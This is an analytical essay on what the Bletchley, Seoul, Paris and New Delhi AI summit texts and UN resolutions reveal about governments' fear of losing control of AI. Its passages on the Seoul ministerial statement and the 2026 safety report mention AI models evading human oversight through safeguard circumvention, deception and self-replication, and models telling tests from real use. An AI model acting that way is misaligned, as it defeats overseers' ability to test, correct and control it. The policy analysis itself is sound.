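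Control comes up once more in the declaration, in the paragraph about companies. The governments agreed that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety. They encouraged developers to be open about their plans for monitoring harmful capabilities, in particular to prevent misuse and "issues of control". The declaration's most specific step against loss of control is therefore one that governments encourage developers to take. In *The AI Seoul Summit*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson write that the declaration calls on developers to submit frontier models for safety testing, but its wording does not go that far.

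A smaller group, which did not include China, went further the next day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records a meeting of ten countries and the EU with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The governments accepted an increasing role in ensuring that people outside the companies evaluate new models before and after release, and they planned to invest public money in the capacity to do this. Britain had launched its AI Safety Institute for this purpose. The declaration does not require any spending of this kind.

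### Why officials said they signed

In public, most officials justified their support by citing the value of working together. The French presidency's spokesperson welcomed a "cooperative work cycle" on risks that certain frontier models could cause, and said France would be happy to host the next summit in person. South Korea's spokesperson called the country a world leader in AI and was delighted that it would co-host the smaller summit before that one. Neither spokesperson mentioned control. Sunak spoke of the future of "our children and grandchildren" and of Britain "once again leading the world".

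President Biden's executive order on AI is better evidence of what American officials feared than the declaration, because an order that puts duties on American companies is harder to explain as politeness to a British host. Biden issued it on 30 October, two days before the summit. It required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and its definition of the models that worried the administration included ones that could evade human control through deception. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), a commentary that academics wrote the following week, mentions the order alongside the declaration and says the declaration "struck all the right chords".

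China's delegate, vice minister of science and technology Wu Zhaohui, told the opening session, "We should ensure that AI always remains under human control," according to RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023). He also wanted a system for testing AI according to its level of risk. His sentence on control is blunter than anything in the declaration, but it is a demand and contains no estimate of danger. A government can insist that AI stay under human control without thinking it at all likely to escape.

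The Chinese delegation gave other reasons for taking part, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*. It called AI governance a matter that bears on the fate of all humanity, wanted developing countries to have more say, and promoted China's Global AI Governance Initiative, launched two weeks earlier. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) reported that Wu also defended the open release of AI models and asserted every nation's right to develop the technology. With the second point, Wu was alluding to American export controls on AI chips, which Washington had tightened on 17 October.

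Signing the Bletchley Declaration also served China's diplomacy beyond the summit. Li Zonghui, a legal scholar, told the state newspaper Global Times that China could speak for the Global South and offer an alternative to the Western approach (*China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance*, 2023). In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, later counted the signature as part of China's record on AI safety, alongside the governance initiative and a Chinese-led UN resolution. A government can benefit from citing such a signature for years, whether or not its leaders fear AI.

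### Seoul: vague leaders and precise ministers

The Seoul Declaration, which leaders agreed six months later, was vaguer than the Bletchley Declaration. It came from the same ten countries and the EU that had met to discuss testing the day after the Bletchley Declaration. They didn't need wording that China would accept, yet they wrote nothing about catastrophe, misuse or control. They referred to "the broad range of risks from AI" and called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals". South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, wanted this wider agenda. Allen and Adamson of CSIS saw some merit in the criticism that the wider agenda diluted what had made the first summit distinctive.

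The ministers were much more specific the next day. In a statement that the Australian government published with the leaders' text, they named the danger that a model could help non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons. They also recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". A propensity is something a model tends to do, not just something it can do if somebody sets it to the task. The word therefore covers more than misuse, because a model with this propensity might evade oversight when no user had asked it to.

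The Seoul ministers' examples were "safeguard circumvention, manipulation and deception, or autonomous replication and adaptation", the last without explicit human approval. Autonomous replication means a system copies itself onto other computers, and adaptation means it adjusts to keep running there. The ministers also acknowledged "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment" of highly capable AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The Bletchley governments had only loosely connected "issues of control" with alignment.

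The ministers at Seoul still hedged. They wrote that severe risks "could be posed by the potential" capability, which qualifies the claim twice, and they asked for more empirical data. But the passage is clearly not about a chatbot's ordinary mistakes.

The governments' promises were weaker than their description of the danger. They recognised their "increasing role" in promoting outside evaluation of frontier models developed in their own countries, and planned to share evaluation datasets "as appropriate". They also planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, described the plan for thresholds more firmly in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*: "For countries,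 we will collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe."

### Who signed which text

The official lists mostly don't show governments dropping out one by one as the wording sharpened. That pattern would have made the governments that stayed look more sincere, and those that left look as if they doubted the danger or disliked what the words might commit them to. The last column of the table concerns the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

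| Country | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Testing statement, 2023 | Seoul Declaration, 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Nominated an expert for the 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, UK | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chile, India, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Netherlands, Nigeria, Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, UAE | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
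| Brazil, Ireland | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| China | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Mexico | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| New Zealand | Joined October 2024 | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Of the three texts, the Seoul Declaration has the mildest wording and the fewest signatories. The Seoul Ministerial Statement is the most specific, and 25 of the 27 countries that signed it had already endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. New Zealand signed the ministerial statement five months before it endorsed Bletchley's softer wording. Ireland's absence from the ministerial statement means little, because the EU signed and Ireland is a member. Brazil's absence is harder to explain, and the British press release does not address it.

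China is missing from the leaders' text because the hosts invited it only to the ministers' day, as CSIS notes. It attended that day but is not named on the resulting statement, the clearest joint statement about AI evading human oversight. The UK government reported that Chinese officials, academics and companies took part in person and that China joined the discussion of safety. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024) lists China among the governments at the ministers' sessions, and MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) confirms that it was present but outside the agreement.

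None of these accounts gives a reason. The clauses on outside evaluation are a likelier obstacle than the wording on evasion, which seems consistent with Wu's demand at Bletchley that AI always remain under human control. Those clauses concern frontier models developed in the signatories' own countries, and China has many developers and little reason to let foreigners influence the testing of their models.

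The politics of the summit could also explain it. The ministers wrote that they were building on priorities "discussed on day 1", to which the hosts had not invited China, and they praised the work of safety institutes when China had no national institute of that kind. Beijing had resented similar treatment the year before. Oliver Dowden, Britain's deputy prime minister, had said it might not be appropriate for China to join sessions of "like-minded" countries, and Global Times quoted a Chinese security expert who called such groups a "small circle" against China. The Japan Times (2023) reported that China claimed to have attended the ministers' meeting on the second day of Bletchley, although Britain left it off the list of attendees and out of the group photograph.

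A Chinese company was among the 16 that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, which required them to publish how they would measure the risks of their models. It is very unlikely that a Chinese company would have signed against Beijing's wishes. The Chinese government's own missing signature is therefore weak evidence about whether its leaders fear losing control of AI. It is better evidence that they would not join a project that Western governments had designed without them.

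### An admission by rivals, or a text nobody needed to refuse

Supporters of the summits can make a good case that Bletchley was a real admission. The US and China were in open conflict over AI, and two weeks earlier Washington had restricted exports of more of the chips Chinese companies needed. Rival governments often block each other's texts out of habit, but these two endorsed the same sentence about catastrophe. Each also went further on its own. Biden's order imposed legal duties, and Wu used stronger language on control than the declaration did.

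Six days before the summit, Andrew Yao, one of China's best-known computer scientists, co-wrote a paper calling for tighter regulation of advanced AI. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, told Henshall that he wouldn't be surprised if the Chinese authors had cleared it with officials. Global Times reported in English that the declaration recognised a "catastrophic risk to humanity", which is stronger than the wording China had accepted.

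Sceptics can answer that the declaration committed governments to nothing they weren't already willing to do. In return, Britain could claim leadership, France and South Korea got to host summits, and China could promote its governance initiative and cite its signature. Drexel also raised the possibility that China's leaders, if they thought they could not keep pace with American AI, might favour strict international safety measures to hold the US back. That motive would be the bias in Crawford and Sobel's model.

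The sceptics have the stronger case on Bletchley. The declaration's clause on control shows that none of the 28 governments found the idea absurd enough, or awkward enough for its industry, to fight it. That is informative, because many ministers would have laughed at the idea a decade earlier. But it falls well short of showing that any particular cabinet feared losing control of AI.

The ministers' statement from Seoul is better evidence, though its value varies a lot between signatories. Rwanda has no frontier developers, so it gave up nothing by supporting evaluations of frontier models "developed in our jurisdictions". The US had most of the world's leading developers, so signing could have caused trouble with them, and the statement matched what Biden had already ordered at home. It is reasonable to conclude that people in the Biden administration took evasion of human oversight seriously,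 but not to conclude the same about most of the other 26 signatories.

That concern may not have outlasted the administration. Donald Trump revoked the executive order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The British government's website now labels the Bletchley and Seoul press releases as the work of the "2022 to 2024 Sunak Conservative government".

### Which promises the governments kept

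Governments kept the promises they made at the two summits roughly in order of how easy they were to keep, starting with the scientific report. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) records that 29 countries and the EU agreed to support it. The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to lead the work under terms that excluded policy recommendations. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, an interim version was ready for Seoul and the full report for the Paris summit of February 2025. A second edition followed in February 2026.

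The second edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists 29 countries, along with the EU, the UN and the OECD, that nominated someone to its advisory panel. The list includes every country that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration except the United States. Bengio confirmed that American officials commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. The US Commerce Department, which was listed in the 2025 edition, did not answer questions about the decision. It is unclear whether the Trump administration objected to the findings or was pulling back from international projects in general.

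The US signed all four political texts in the table and then withdrew from the scientific work. China, by contrast, signed only the broadest of the four but has stayed involved in that work, including a report with a chapter on loss of control. Neither fact should count for much by itself. Nominating an expert takes only some of that expert's time, the panel gave "technical feedback only", and the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

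The second promise was a network of government institutes that test AI. The Seoul Statement of Intent, an annex to the leaders' declaration, described it only as a "shared ambition", but the network launched six months later in San Francisco, on 21 November 2024. The Canadian government's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the mission statement from the launch, sets out the institutes' aims of helping governments understand the risks of advanced AI and suggesting ways to reduce the harm. Germany and Italy had signed the statement of intent but are not members in their own right, and Kenya is a member without having signed.

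In December 2025 the members dropped the word "safety" from the group's name, which became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, does not contain the word "risk". The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, talked about trust, and the announcement presents public trust as important because it helps people adopt AI. Britain had already renamed its own institute the AI Security Institute.

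A change of name can reflect a change in what governments want to say publicly, with little change in the work. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the British institute AISI, describes the network's first guidance document, which the members completed around the time of a meeting in Seoul in 2026. The document advises outside testers on choosing benchmarks, comparing results and finding out the most that a model can do. The members, which still include the US, plan to turn next to AI agents, the kind of system that ministers at the Seoul summit had wanted more data about.

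The American institute is less settled. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, and it raises concerns about the centre's independence. Euronews' *US centre for AI safety left leaderless* (2026) reported the next day that the centre had no head. White House officials might want to be closer to the testing because they worry about what it will find, or because they want a say in what the centre publishes.

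The promise to set risk thresholds was the one that could have had consequences, because a government that agrees on a threshold has to decide what to do when one of its own companies crosses it. Ministers aimed to have proposals ready before the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contains no thresholds. By then Sunak had lost an election and South Korea's parliament had impeached Yoon, so neither chairman of the Seoul leaders' session was in a position to press for them. Companies did more than governments, and Bengio and colleagues report that twelve published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of frontier models in 2025, though most such measures remain voluntary.

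Missing the deadline doesn't prove that the ministers were insincere when they set it. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, wrote in a foreword to the 2026 report that the world's frameworks for managing risk are "still immature, with limited quantitative benchmarks and significant evidence gaps". The gap is widest for the danger the ministers had described most vividly, that AI might evade oversight. A tester can ask a model for help with a pathogen and grade the answer. Measuring a model's tendency to evade oversight is much harder, because a model that behaves well during a test may behave differently afterwards. Bengio and colleagues found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

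## Why did the US and UK refuse to sign in Paris in 2025, and what does a refusal show?

On 11 February 2025, 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission endorsed a Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. China signed, as did India, which co-chaired the Paris summit with France. The United States and the United Kingdom refused, though both had signed at Bletchley fifteen months earlier and again in Seoul. The two governments seem to have had quite different complaints, although headlines put their refusals together.

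### What the other governments signed

The Paris statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), lists six priorities: wider access to AI, ethical and trustworthy AI, innovation, the future of work, environmental sustainability and international cooperation. Its practical measures were a platform for public-interest AI projects, an observatory on AI's energy use and a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs.

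The Paris statement uses the word "risk" once, in a promise to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity", roughly the risks from false or manipulated content. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and listed "safe" and "secure" among desirable qualities, but they did not mention catastrophe, biological weapons, cyberattacks or human control.

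The French organisers had intended this. Transformer's *Leaked* printed a draft dated 30 January that matches the final text almost word for word, and quoted Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit for France, dismissing catastrophic risks as "science fiction". The opening address repeated this dismissal, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary by the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. The organisers put discussion of the first International AI Safety Report in a back room, and groups wanting to present work on security threats hired hotel rooms around the city.

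France also had commercial reasons to avoid frightening people. It announced €109 billion of investment in French AI and invited more than 1,000 participants, whereas Britain had capped its summit at 100. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* notes that the larger guest list made consensus much harder to reach but helped France attract money. Some people preferred the new emphasis on its merits. *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, by Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, welcomed the move away from the earlier summits' focus on AI safety but found the summit as a whole disappointing. A government could therefore sign because it didn't believe catastrophic risk was real, because it thought other harms were more pressing, or because France had asked.

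It was probably too late to change the wording by the time leaders arrived. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that EU governments unanimously approved the text in writing on 6 February, four days before the summit opened.

### The British explanation

Britain took most of the day to explain its refusal. The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit* reported that Downing Street at first would not comment on "live" discussions. A spokesperson then said that the government only ever signed up to initiatives in the national interest. In a fuller explanation, reported in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, the government said it agreed with much of the declaration but that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not "sufficiently address harder questions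 around national security and the challenge AI poses to it".

Twycross (2025), a letter from a British minister to a member of the House of Lords, repeats the two complaints five months later in nearly the same words. This shows that the government kept to its explanation, but the letter adds no detail about which questions were the harder ones.

Britain's complaint about national security can be read as a concern about civil threats, such as criminals who use AI to break into hospital networks. Much of what worries security officials is not military, and Britain had already accepted that summit statements would cover only civil uses of AI. A note at the top of the Paris text, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), sets that limit "in line with the approach of previous Summits". The Bletchley governments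 had named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern, and the Paris governments dropped both. On this reading, Britain refused because the text was too weak on danger.

The complaint about governance is more ambiguous. A government might want practical clarity because it hopes for firmer international rules, or because it doesn't want to endorse rules that nobody has spelled out. One person close to the British government told the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive", according to *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, Unique Tokens' repost of the newspaper's report. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) reported that Downing Street also said the text did not reflect its position on "opportunity and security". The word "opportunity" suggests that it wanted fewer restrictions. Michael Birtwistle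 of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with.

Other British statements from the same period are better evidence of how worried the government was about AI. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, who represented Britain in Paris, had said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs", as quoted by RUSI. That went much further than anything Britain had signed, so it is hard to read the refusal as a sign that the government had stopped worrying.

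### What the Americans objected to

The US gave no official reasons, as the Law Gazette noted, so outsiders have a speech and some anonymous briefing to go on.

Vice President JD Vance addressed the summit on the day of the signing (transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". He warned that established companies often ask for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors, and he criticised European regulation at length. Near the end he conceded that safety worries would not all "go out the window", but said that "focus matters".

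Vance's speech was public and came from the second most senior person in the administration, but it is a weak explanation of the refusal because he never mentioned the summit statement. It is also less reliable as evidence of the administration's beliefs, because the US wanted Europeans to buy American AI and regulate it lightly, and so had a reason to play down the danger whatever its actual view.

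Vance did describe one danger, the misuse of AI by adversaries. He said that authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it for surveillance and propaganda, and he promised to stop adversaries from getting "AI capabilities that threaten all of our people". He closed by comparing AI to the sword of the Marquis de Lafayette, the French general who fought in the American Revolution. He said such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands and tools for liberty in the right ones. Because a sword does nothing until somebody picks it up, the comparison suits a person who worries about misuse by enemies and gives little thought to AI acting outside anyone's direction. But it was a closing flourish and may not reflect a considered view.

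The anonymous reports describe US objections to the statement's wording, but they differ on which wording. An official from a signatory country who was present for the talks told the Financial Times that language about multilateralism had put the Americans off. Storyfa's *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, a copy of a report in The Times, says the US had pushed to remove the language on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. According to RUSI, The Times had reported a day earlier that the US did not want the statement to refer to existential risk, the environment or the United Nations.

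The US demand to leave out existential risk would reveal the most about American beliefs, but it can't explain the refusal. Neither the draft of 30 January nor the final text mentioned the subject, so the Americans had what they wanted on that point. But the final text kept its references to the environment and the UN, and the words "inclusive" and "sustainable", which are both in the title.

None of these sources is ideal. The official who blamed multilateralism worked for a government that had signed, and may have been glad to make the US look hostile to cooperation. But the reports fit the administration's other decisions. Three weeks earlier, on his first day in office, Trump had ordered withdrawals from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. The US most likely refused over paragraphs that had nothing to do with how dangerous AI is.

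### Did Britain follow Washington?

Plenty of people thought Britain was following the United States. The Times wrote that Downing Street "appears to have sided with Washington". Trump was imposing tariffs on steel and aluminium that week, and Britain was trying not to provoke him. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of Britain's AI Safety Institute, had told Transformer before the summit that if the Americans declined to sign, the UK should strongly consider declining too. UKAI, a trade association, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners.

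The UK government repeatedly denied that it had followed Washington. "This is not about the U.S.," a Downing Street spokesman said, according to Newsday (2025). The next day, in LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration*, the communities minister Alex Norris answered "No" to the same question and said the government decides on what is best for the British people. These denials count for little, since a government that had followed Washington would have issued them too. The Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI* reported that Starmer's spokesperson was "not aware of the US reasons or position", which is difficult to take literally because The Times had published the reported American demands the day before.

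Britain's other actions and statements that week are better evidence of its motives, and they suggest that pleasing Trump was not its priority. On the day it refused to sign the main text, Britain joined the summit's coalition for sustainable AI, although "sustainable" was reportedly one of the words that annoyed the Americans. Kyle had said on the Monday that Britain would not soften its online safety rules to appease Washington and would go ahead with mandatory AI testing that covered American companies. A minister trying above all to please Trump would have kept quiet about both. However, the promise on testing committed the government to little. In July, Twycross was still describing AI legislation as an "ambition" and the proposals as something the government was refining.

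Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* calls the idea that Britain refused in order to please Trump "undeniably convenient" and looks instead for domestic causes in the development of British AI policy and the programme of Keir Starmer's government. Both explanations can be true. Britain was probably genuinely dissatisfied with a vague text, and the American refusal made it much easier to act on that dissatisfaction, because refusing alone would have been a conspicuous insult to France.

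Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye also signed the Bletchley declaration but are missing from the Paris list. They attracted far less attention than the US and UK. Without stated reasons, their absence doesn't show whether they objected to the text, didn't send an official who could sign, or didn't get round to signing.

### A refusal without a reason

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that works on extreme risks, urged countries not to sign the Paris statement because it was so vague, CSIS reported. A refusal alone therefore doesn't show whether a government agreed with the institute or thought the text was a step towards stifling a valuable industry.

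What a refusal shows about a government's beliefs depends heavily on the reason for it. Of the 200 invented governments in the earlier calculation, 60 fear loss of control and 140 do not. Suppose all 200 are offered a bland text like the Paris one, and 12 of the fearful governments refuse it, nine because it is too weak on danger and three because it is too restrictive. Suppose 21 of the others also refuse, three because it is too weak (they may be worried about hackers) and 18 because it is too restrictive.

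| What an observer learns | Fearful governments | Other governments | Estimate moves from 0.30 to |
|---|---|---|---|
| It refused, and no more | 12 | 21 | 0.36 |
| It refused because the text was too weak | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| It refused because the text was too restrictive | 3 | 18 | 0.14 |
| It says the text was too weak, and may be pretending | 10 | 9 | 0.53 |

An observer learns almost nothing from a refusal alone. Knowing the true reason would change the estimate a lot, in one direction or the other. But governments choose which reason to give, and "we wanted it to be tougher" sounds better than "we didn't want to be tied down". In the last row, a third of the governments with the second motive claim the first, which lowers the estimate from 0.75 to about 0.53.

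Britain's public complaint about national security suggests fear of AI, but an anonymous remark about restrictive wording suggests the complaint may have been partly a cover. Even if the complaint was sincere, "national security" more naturally describes misuse than loss of control. The US refusal should leave an observer's estimate of American fear roughly unchanged, because a government that fears AI is about as likely to object to the words "inclusive" and "United Nations" as one that doesn't. Vance's speech is a reason to lower that estimate a little, and would have been even if he had signed.

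### Had the belief changed, or only the government?

The US accepted the Bletchley Declaration under Joe Biden and refused the Paris statement under Donald Trump. Shivaram (2025), reporting for the American radio network NPR, presents Vance's speech as continuing Trump's criticism of Biden's more wary approach. Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Financial Times that the speech was "a 180-degree turnaround".

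An election can change a government's beliefs about AI risk in a day without anybody changing their mind, because it replaces the people who set policy. Biden's officials may have been just as worried in February 2025 as they were in November 2023, when the US signed the Bletchley Declaration, but they were no longer in office. A treaty would have bound the Trump administration until it formally withdrew. The declaration was not a treaty, so the American signature could lose its force without anyone cancelling it.

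The new administration was plausibly less afraid of AI, and not just less inclined to say so, but this is unproved. Trump's revocation of Biden's order on AI safety reporting is stronger evidence than a speech. Yet an official could fear loss of control and still think the reporting rules were useless, or that falling behind China was the greater danger.

The British case more clearly separates a change of government from a change in stated beliefs about AI risk. Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024, after Bletchley, but the new ministers went on warning about loss of control. They also kept the testing institute that Sunak had founded, although they dropped "safety" from its name a few days after the Paris summit. Britain refused to sign even though its stated fear had not changed. A change of government isn't enough to produce a refusal either, since Indonesia and the Netherlands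 had both changed leaders since Bletchley and both signed in Paris.

An American or British signature is evidence about the administration that signed. The November 2023 signatures are evidence about the officials around Biden and Sunak, and by 2025 they revealed little about Washington's policy. Xi Jinping has led China throughout, so an observer can't discount the Chinese signatures because of a change in leadership.

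### New Delhi, where almost everybody signed

The US and UK both endorsed the declaration from the next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that 88 countries and organisations had endorsed it by 21 February, and that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined soon after. The official text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now lists 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Besides the US and UK, they include China, Russia and Ukraine, and Israel and Iran.

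The declaration covers skills, scientific collaboration, energy efficiency and access to computing. The words "risk", "harm", "safety" and "control" do not appear in it, and "voluntary" appears ten times. Fortune (2026) described the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

Governments reused one phrase from Bletchley in New Delhi. In 2023 they had called "deepening our understanding" of the risks of frontier AI especially urgent, and this time they wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important".

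| | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed by | 28 countries and the EU at the summit | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency |
| Worst danger named | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Risks to "information integrity" | None |
| Human control of AI | "Issues of control" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
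| US and UK | Both signed | Both refused | Both signed |

The New Delhi declaration, which the Trump administration signed a year after refusing the Paris statement, helps to explain that refusal. Neither text mentions catastrophe or loss of control, so fear of AI, or the lack of it, can't account for the different decisions. The wording that reportedly annoyed the Americans can, because "inclusive", "sustainable" and "United Nations" are all missing from the New Delhi text, which also contains a phrase about "respecting national sovereignty". The comparison supports the press reports, though it isn't a clean one, because the host was different and the administration may have wanted something from India.

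The same comparison is awkward for Britain. Downing Street objected in 2025 that the Paris declaration lacked clarity on global governance and avoided the hard questions on national security. The New Delhi declaration had even less clarity on governance, since its signatories mostly "take note" of voluntary initiatives, and its single short section on security named no threat. By its own standard, Britain should have refused again, but it signed, as Washington did. Perhaps ministers had stopped expecting these summits to deal with security and had moved that work elsewhere. But the two governments refused together and then signed together, and the British explanation fits only the refusal. This is better evidence that Washington's choice influenced Britain's than anything said in Paris at the time.

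A signature on the New Delhi text doesn't show whether a government feared losing control of AI, because governments could sign it equally readily with or without that fear. Near-universal agreement does show that the drafters had found wording that everyone could accept without giving anything up, including pairs of governments that were at war or close to it. Any government that feared loss of control could have held out for a sentence about it, but none cared enough to block the text at that meeting. This weakly suggests that they didn't think the subject was worth a quarrel with the host, though they could still have considered it important.

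In February 2026, Britain signed a declaration that did not contain the word "risk". In December 2025, its own AI Security Institute had written that, in a worst case, unintended behaviour by AI models "could lead to catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". A member of the House of Lords read that passage to the chamber on 29 January 2026, about three weeks before Britain signed (Parallel Parliament, 2026). According to a House of Lords Library briefing, the institute had also found that some of the abilities a model would need to evade human control were improving. The briefing added that experts disagree about when, if ever, this will become a significant risk.

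## What do UN General Assembly resolutions on AI show?

At a summit, a government can endorse a declaration or decline to. At the UN General Assembly it has more choices, and the UN publishes most of them. A government can sponsor or co-sponsor a resolution, stay silent while it passes, or vote yes, no or abstain, sometimes on single paragraphs. It can then explain its position in a speech. But governments vote only if one of them asks for a vote.

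### How a resolution passes

When the General Assembly adopts a resolution by consensus, the official record carries only a line such as "Adopted without vote". The record is therefore the same for a government that fears AI and one that has little interest in it.

Co-sponsoring a text shows slightly more support than silence, since a government has to ask to be listed. But it still takes little effort, because sponsors canvass for names, and a government may agree in return for help with another draft.

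In a recorded vote, the UN publishes how each state voted. Many draft resolutions on AI go first to one of the Assembly's main committees, where every member state has a seat, and the full Assembly votes again some weeks later. Delegates may explain their votes. The United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025) records the chair of the disarmament committee allowing five minutes for each explanation, before or after the vote, and reminding sponsors that they could not explain votes on their own drafts. A delegation that had pressed the wrong button could register how it had meant to vote, and the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) includes these "voting intentions" with the results.

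Governments can also make claims in an explanation of vote without having to act on them, but each government or small group writes its own, so readers can compare them. A vote without an explanation is easy to misread. In November 2026, for example, the United States said it could not support a draft on sand and dust storms because the text referred to meetings held in Tehran, so its position doesn't show that it underestimates the danger of dust storms.

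The table sets out the Assembly's main resolutions on AI up to the end of 2025.

| Resolution | Led by | Adoption | Dangers named | Loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/265, March 2024 | United States | Consensus | Discrimination, false information, malicious use, harm to human rights | No |
| 78/311, July 2024 | China | Consensus | Mainly a widening gap between rich and poor countries | No |
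| 79/239, December 2024, military AI | Netherlands and South Korea | 159 for, 2 against, 5 abstaining | Arms races, escalation | No |
| 79/325, August 2025, scientific panel and dialogue | Spain and Costa Rica steered the talks | Consensus | "Risks" in general, alongside opportunities | No |
| 80/23, December 2025, AI in nuclear command | Mexico | 118 for, 9 against, 44 abstaining | Accidental, unintended or unauthorised nuclear use | In a narrow form: less human control over nuclear systems |

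### The texts that nobody voted on

The first UN General Assembly resolution on AI, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), covers only civilian AI. More than 120 states, including China, joined the United States in backing it, according to UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. About 70 members neither put their names to it nor objected.

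In the strongest passage of resolution 78/265, the Assembly called on states to stop using AI systems that "pose undue risks to the enjoyment of human rights" (quoted in Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, 2024). The resolution also mentions human oversight, but as a way for people to have automated decisions reviewed. A bank would satisfy that provision by letting rejected borrowers appeal to a member of staff.

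The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, used much stronger language when she introduced the text, saying AI posed "existential, universal challenges", according to SC Magazine's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use*. Her next sentence was about deepfakes and political debate. As in the Bletchley discussions, "existential" did not refer to human survival, so a search of diplomatic speeches for the word would wrongly count this one as a warning about human survival.

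China's resolution, 78/311, followed in July 2024 with more than 140 co-sponsors, and the United States did not block it. It is about capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries acquire the skills, data and computing power that AI needs. It also calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", which Beijing can cite when it objects to American export controls on chips.

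In resolution 79/325, the Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's job is to summarise research on the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of civilian AI without prescribing policy. A government could support this because it feared AI, because it wanted a say in discussions that richer countries had dominated, or because it thought the panel's reports would do no harm.

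There was less agreement on resolution 79/325 than the record suggested. The Assembly adopted the resolution, which set the panel's terms of reference, without a vote in August 2025. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The Trump administration was already in office in August, but the record from that month does not show its opposition.

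Adoption by consensus shows that no member disliked a text enough to oppose it openly, but the wording explains much of that. Almost any government can want AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", whether it worries about biased hiring software or about systems that escape human control. The phrase also doesn't imply that current systems lack these qualities.

### Military AI and the American change of vote

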